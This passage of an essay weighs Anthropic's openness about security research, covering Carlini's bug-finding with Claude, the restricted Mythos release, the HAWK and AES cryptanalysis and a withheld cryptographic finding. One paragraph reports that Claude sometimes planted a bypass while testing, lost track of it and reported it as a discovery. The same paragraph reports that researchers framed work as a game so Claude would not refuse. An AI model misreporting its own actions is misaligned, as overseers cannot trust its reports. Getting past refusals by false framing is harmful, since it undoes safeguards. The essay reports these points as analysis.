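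Carlini's work has shifted from attacking AI models to using them to find flaws in other software. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), he said that for a long time the models were "too dumb" to help him attack anything else. That changed within about a year. He and his colleagues started with programs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that has run automated tests on open-source software for years, so that nobody could say Claude had only found flaws in untested code. They also sent Mozilla 122 inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla confirmed that all 122 were bugs and, as Carlini remembered it, gave 22 of them entries in the public register of security flaws.

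He then tried Claude on Ghost, a popular publishing system with no previous critical flaw on record. Claude found one that let someone without an account take over a site, and wrote the attack.

This is a substantial output, but most of it is a poor test of whether Anthropic is more open than DeepMind. The flaws were in other people's software, and a report that Claude found 500 of them advertises Claude. The two papers DeepMind reportedly blocked were awkward for Google or OpenAI. The equivalent at Anthropic would be a paper that makes Claude look bad, and nothing in the table quite fits. *The Attacker Moves Second* is the closest to Carlini's old work, but DeepMind employees were among its authors, so it presumably passed DeepMind's review too.

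The essay is a somewhat better test, because Carlini was warning about the kind of product his employer sells. He also shared unflattering details on the podcast. His team told Claude that it was playing a hacking game, partly so that it wouldn't refuse, and they used the same model that Anthropic sold to the public. So Carlini was publicly describing a way around Claude's safeguards. He added that Claude sometimes put a bypass into a program while testing it, lost the record of doing so, and later reported the bypass as a discovery. A company very nervous about its image would have preferred him to leave both stories out, but an interview may not need the approvals that a paper needs.

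Carlini does not seem to have said publicly whether Anthropic's publication review is easier than DeepMind's, and his special assurances would make his experience a poor guide to that of his colleagues. The company's decisions about what to release are better evidence of its general practice, and it made three in 2026 that attracted a lot of attention.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a new model, Claude Mythos, to test. Carlini's job there is to find out whether hackers could use the company's models for spying, theft or sabotage. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, he tried Mythos on his laptop between events at a wedding in Bali and was staggered by what it could do.

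Anthropic announced Mythos in April but gave access to only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two.

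The argument for restricting Mythos is that these flaws need fixing before attackers get a tool this good. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the restriction necessary and every alternative "vastly worse". Carlini's Firefox and Ghost results, which came from an older and weaker model, support this argument. He pointed out that the amount of work needed to find flaws used to keep most people out. Software companies need time to write repairs and their customers need time to install them, while an attacker with Mythos could start immediately.

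The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objected to how little it had let outsiders check. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they compared the announcement to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often Mythos raised a false alarm. Other models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing bugs in code that has none. A handful of false alarms for each real flaw would make Mythos a revolution in hacking, but if there are thousands, a skilled person still has to sort through them.

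Safety is a good reason to restrict Mythos, but that doesn't extend to keeping its false-alarm rate private. An attacker would learn very little from the rate, and it would have helped everyone else judge whether the restriction was justified. Carlini had been able to say that all 122 Firefox crashes were real. Anthropic may not have known the rate for Mythos, since somebody would have had to check a large sample of its reports by hand, but in that case it could have said so.

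Schneier and Lie also worried about who was left out. Mythos probably works best on the kinds of widely used software in its training data, and the makers of that software got access first. Its training covered less about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who understands one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, while the researchers who might defend those systems had no access. They wanted academics and specialists to have access too, and they called for independent audits. Carlini made a similar point when he left DeepMind, writing that no organisation could work everything out alone.

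They also doubted that Mythos was unique. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. This weakens the case for the restriction, though perhaps not by much, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it.

The restriction was for safety, and coverage of the April announcement mentions no date for lifting it. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months, which would mean until about August, counting from April.

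Refusing to sell a model doesn't directly conflict with Carlini's belief that security research should be "open by default", because a company can still publish everything it has learned from testing the model. The missing false-alarm rate is a more serious conflict, though it is a smaller matter than the headlines about a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic has since published more about the flaws themselves. The web page for its *Frontier Red Team*, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, links to a dashboard on coordinated disclosure and to a service that scans open-source projects whose developers ask for it.

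### The attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Mythos did most of the work, at a cost of roughly $100,000 per attack. Almost everything known about how the company handled them comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The first attack was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to survive attacks by quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition at NIST, the US standards institute, after two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. Exploiting it reduced the expected work of recovering a key from a small version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million,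 from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but as the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green (2026) pointed out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Full AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, but cryptographers often practise on versions with fewer. Mythos made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still useless in practice, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

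Anthropic released full papers on both attacks, working code for the HAWK attack, and a record of Claude's reasoning as it found the main idea for the AES attack. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and it posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when the papers came out. This was coordinated disclosure with a wait of four to eight weeks, shorter than the usual 90 days. The short wait was reasonable because nobody had deployed HAWK, so users had nothing to fix.

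Anthropic also delayed some results to check them. Mythos took a week to devise the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic had also found attacks on weakened forms of other ciphers, including LEA, and promised the full results after more checking. If the checking is eventually finished, this kind of delay is hard to object to, because it protects readers from mistakes.

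The July papers are the clearest case of Anthropic being open by default, but they were also easy to publish. NIST runs its competition in public so that people will attack the candidates. No customer was at risk, and neither Anthropic nor a rival had anything to be embarrassed about. The attacks were on cryptography, so the papers reveal nothing about flaws in Claude itself, the kind Carlini most wanted researchers to share.

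The US government and some of Anthropic's industry partners received advance copies. There is no public sign that officials asked for changes. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that put people in immediate danger, and said that universities, governments and industry should help answer that question.

### Weaknesses in cryptography that people use

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

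According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) repeats these assurances from the companies' statement, so it does not independently confirm them. US cybersecurity authorities had also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they had been talking to the companies for some time. Outside cryptographers cannot check these claims until they know which algorithm is involved.

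*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the private talks between the companies and the government back to the summer. In late July, Anthropic had called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it had found so far. It may have found the more serious weaknesses soon afterwards, which would fit both accounts, but outsiders can't establish the order of events without the missing dates.

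Safety is the obvious reason for the secrecy, and a strong one here. Unlike HAWK, which had no users, this cryptography protects a great many people who cannot respond quickly. Even naming the algorithm would show attackers where to focus their computing power. The advice to move to the post-quantum standards gives defenders a course of action while revealing much less.

The government had another motive. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which led the response, breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, so it may disagree with ordinary users about when to publish. Still, it has publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which would make the weaknesses less useful to everyone, including the NSA.

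The companies gave no end date, and choosing one would be difficult. One company can repair an ordinary software flaw, but when the weakness is in the mathematics, everyone who relies on it has to switch to something else. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but the American and British authorities have set a general target of the start of 2031. Publication could do harm even after that. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new cryptography won't protect messages they have already copied.

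The December decision is an exception to openness about security, and it may last a very long time. It is defensible because the companies gave a specific reason. Carlini's argument for openness also applies less strongly to cryptographers, who have studied their subject openly for decades and have more to build on than machine-learning researchers do. But the exception has no end date, so somebody needs to keep checking whether the reason still holds, and the companies did not say who would do that.

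On 30 November, five days earlier, Anthropic published new findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the leading post-quantum schemes. One was an attack that would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources to threaten any system now in use. Anthropic seems willing to publish attacks on important cryptography when nobody can carry them out, which makes it more believable that it withheld the others mainly because they were dangerous.

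Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argued that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She therefore wants discoverers to give defenders time to respond to a dangerous finding, but to keep looking for more. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

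Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement to defend continuing the research. But her argument also weakens the case for long secrecy. If adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway, withholding a method only delays them, and it becomes less useful as other people catch up. The two companies made their discoveries separately, as did the two teams that found the logit-bias flaw in 2024. Secrecy also prevents the independent review that Goldwasser credits for cryptography's strength. Two researchers needed a month to check one attack on weakened AES, and outside experts might find the new weaknesses more or less serious than the companies think.

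VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had also asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Their December statement announced no pause. The LessWrong user interstice (2026), who reposted VandeHei's article, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some of the most advanced models. If that is right, Anthropic no longer has full control over some decisions about what it can release, regardless of what its managers told Carlini in 2025.
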